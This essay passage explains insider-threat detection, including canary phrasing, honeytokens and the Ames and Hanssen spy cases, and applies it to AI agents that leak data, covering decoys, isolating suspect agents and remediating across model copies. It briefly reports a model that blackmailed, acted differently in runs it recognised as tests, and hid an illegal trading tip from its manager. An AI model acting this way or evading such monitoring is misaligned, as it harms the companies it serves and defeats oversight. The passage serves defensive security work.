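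A match shows which copy leaked, but its recipient may not be the leaker. Reader 613 may have left the memo on a printer, or someone may have broken into his email.

Two readers can defeat the scheme by comparing their copies. The copies will differ in five places on average, and the readers can choose either phrase in each place. If their mixture matches neither original, there is about a 98 percent chance that it matches a colleague's copy, because 1,000 of the 1,024 versions are in use. Investigators would then have apparent proof against an innocent person.

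Varying the wording in more places helps. With 100 places, a random mixture of two copies would match each of the two leakers' copies in about 75 places and an innocent reader's in about 50. A particular innocent reader's copy would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching in 75 or more. But a short memo doesn't have 100 places where the wording can change without looking odd.

Even the longer version fails if the leaker describes the memo in his own words, because all the chosen phrases disappear. The author could instead vary a fact, such as the date of a meeting, which can survive paraphrasing. But then honest readers would also have false information, and some might miss the meeting.

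### Honeytokens

A honeytoken can be a decoy record or credential as well as a file. A company might leave a false password in a folder and set up an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. The alarm doesn't depend on knowing anyone's normal behaviour, so it can detect a patient insider who copies only a few files a day.

Decoys cause fewer false alarms than most monitoring, but they still cause some. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has one thief, who has a 30 percent chance of opening a decoy file within a year. Each of the other 999 has a 0.1 percent chance of opening it by accident. The company should expect about one false alarm a year, and an employee who sets off the alarm has about a 23 percent chance of being the thief. If the file has a tempting name such as "executive salaries" and 2 percent of honest employees open it, that chance falls to about 1.5 percent. Backup programs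 and virus scanners also open files automatically, so the company has to exclude them or set the alarm to go off only when someone uses the file's contents.

Experiments provide some evidence that decoys work. In the Tularosa study, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional security testers attack a computer network. Decoy computers hindered the attackers even when the researchers had told them to expect deception. But the testers didn't know the network, while an employee may know which files her team really uses. The study also doesn't show how often honest staff would set off decoys in a normal year, and good field data on that are hard to find.

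Hanssen's searches suggest that a decoy could have caught him. He repeatedly searched for the locations of his own exchange sites, which almost nobody else at the FBI had reason to look up. An alert on those place names would have worked much like a honeytoken, but the FBI would first have had to know where the sites were. It could more easily have planted a false file about a search for a mole and recorded who opened it.

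### Watching a suspect, and assessing the damage

Investigators who have identified a likely spy may not have enough evidence to convict him. If they stop him at once, he may go free and his contacts will disappear, but he may do more harm while they wait.

The FBI watched Ames closely for most of a year. It tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his rubbish, where it found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. Ames kept his access to secrets during this time, and in autumn 1993 a change to the CIA's computers gave him more. He copied classified cables onto disks but, as far as the records show, had no chance to hand them over in person. The FBI arrested him in February 1994 because he was about to travel to Moscow on official business and postponing the trip again might have alerted him.

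The FBI reduced the risk with Hanssen by offering him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily. He started on January 13, 2001. A month later, agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and on February 18 they arrested him after he left a package in return.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that the CIA review a suspect's access and limit it without alerting him. Reassigning him can do this if his new managers know the reason. Ames's managers in the counternarcotics centre learned that he was under investigation only shortly before the FBI's intensive inquiry began.

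Damage assessment begins with everything the insider could access, because he may not remember or admit what he took. Ames acknowledged betraying more than 100 Soviet and East European cases, but he had access to several hundred others and said he couldn't recall which of those he had passed on. He and Hanssen both agreed to answer investigators' questions as part of their guilty pleas. An assessment also has to cover the information the organisation received. The KGB sent the CIA false information through informants Ames had already exposed, so analysts had to question old reports that had no direct connection to him.

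The losses went beyond informants. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee described Ames's disclosures as a "veritable library" of secret intelligence estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA*.

### What carries over to software agents

A company that finds its customer records for sale can list the AI agents that had access to them, just as it would list staff. The list of agents may be more useful, because a good log shows which agent opened each record and on whose behalf. But if 50 agents share one account, the company won't be able to tell who had access, just as the FBI couldn't in 1987.

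A company also has to be willing to look for insiders. Martin and Mercer note that few cases of AI insiders have been found, which they say is unsurprising because nobody is actively searching for them. Having so few known cases is therefore weak evidence that AI insiders are rare.

Decoys work on software agents, but an agent that has to summarise a folder will open every file in it, including a decoy that contains a false password. The alarm should sound when the agent tries to log in with that password or send it somewhere, not when it reads the file. Identifying marks in a document's wording are less useful, because summarising the document removes them.

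If the agent is still leaking data, the company should cancel its credentials immediately, including open sessions and any passwords it could have read. The company should save the agent's logs, memory, standing instructions and model version before anyone restarts or deletes it, because a restart might erase a planted instruction that is the best evidence of what happened. The company can then assess the damage, starting with every file the agent could reach and every other agent that relied on its output.

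Watching a suspected AI agent is riskier than watching a suspected person, because the agent can take so much data in a few minutes. A company could move the agent to a copy of its systems that contains false data, much as the FBI moved Hanssen to headquarters to monitor him. The agent may behave differently if it detects the change.

Other methods rely on things that software doesn't have:

- **Punishment.** Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought detection very likely. He had a salary, a family and his freedom to lose. An agent has none of these, although the threat of prison may still deter an outsider who directs it, and liability may make its operator more careful. Claude blackmailed less often in runs that it had identified as tests, but that doesn't show that it feared a penalty.
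- **Interviews.** When investigators questioned Ames in 1991, he twice brought up an old violation for leaving his safe open. He probably wanted to offer an innocent explanation for the losses, but it made him look more suspicious. A model's answers are harder to interpret. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model traded shares on an illegal tip and consistently hid the reason when it reported to its manager. They think this can be explained without intent to deceive, but its account was misleading either way. Rerunning the agent will usually reveal more.
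- **Personal finances.** Ames spent about four times his take-home pay, and bought two Jaguars in three years. An agent has no lifestyle to compare with its salary. Investigators can follow the stolen data instead, and look for payments to any person who might have directed the agent.

### When identical copies remain

Arresting Ames ended his spying, although Hanssen was still at the FBI. Removing an AI agent may achieve much less. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of one model to answer customer email, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a file in any month. The chance of at least one leak in a month is about 18 percent. Deleting a copy that has leaked a file, leaving 199, lowers that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

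What the company has to fix depends on the cause.

| Cause of the leak | What may remain after the agent is gone | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's credential | Other credentials that the thief copied | Every credential the thief could have reached |
| Someone planted text in a shared mailbox | The text, which other copies may read | The text, and any agent memories that contain it |
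| The standing instructions were faulty | The same instructions in other copies | The instructions of every copy |
| The model has a harmful tendency | The same tendency in every copy | The model, or the access of every agent that uses it |

Until investigators know the cause, it is safest to assume that the other copies could do the same thing. Stopping all 200 might leave customers without answers for days. The company could instead block every copy from opening attachments or sending files, but let them keep answering simple questions while investigators test one in isolation.
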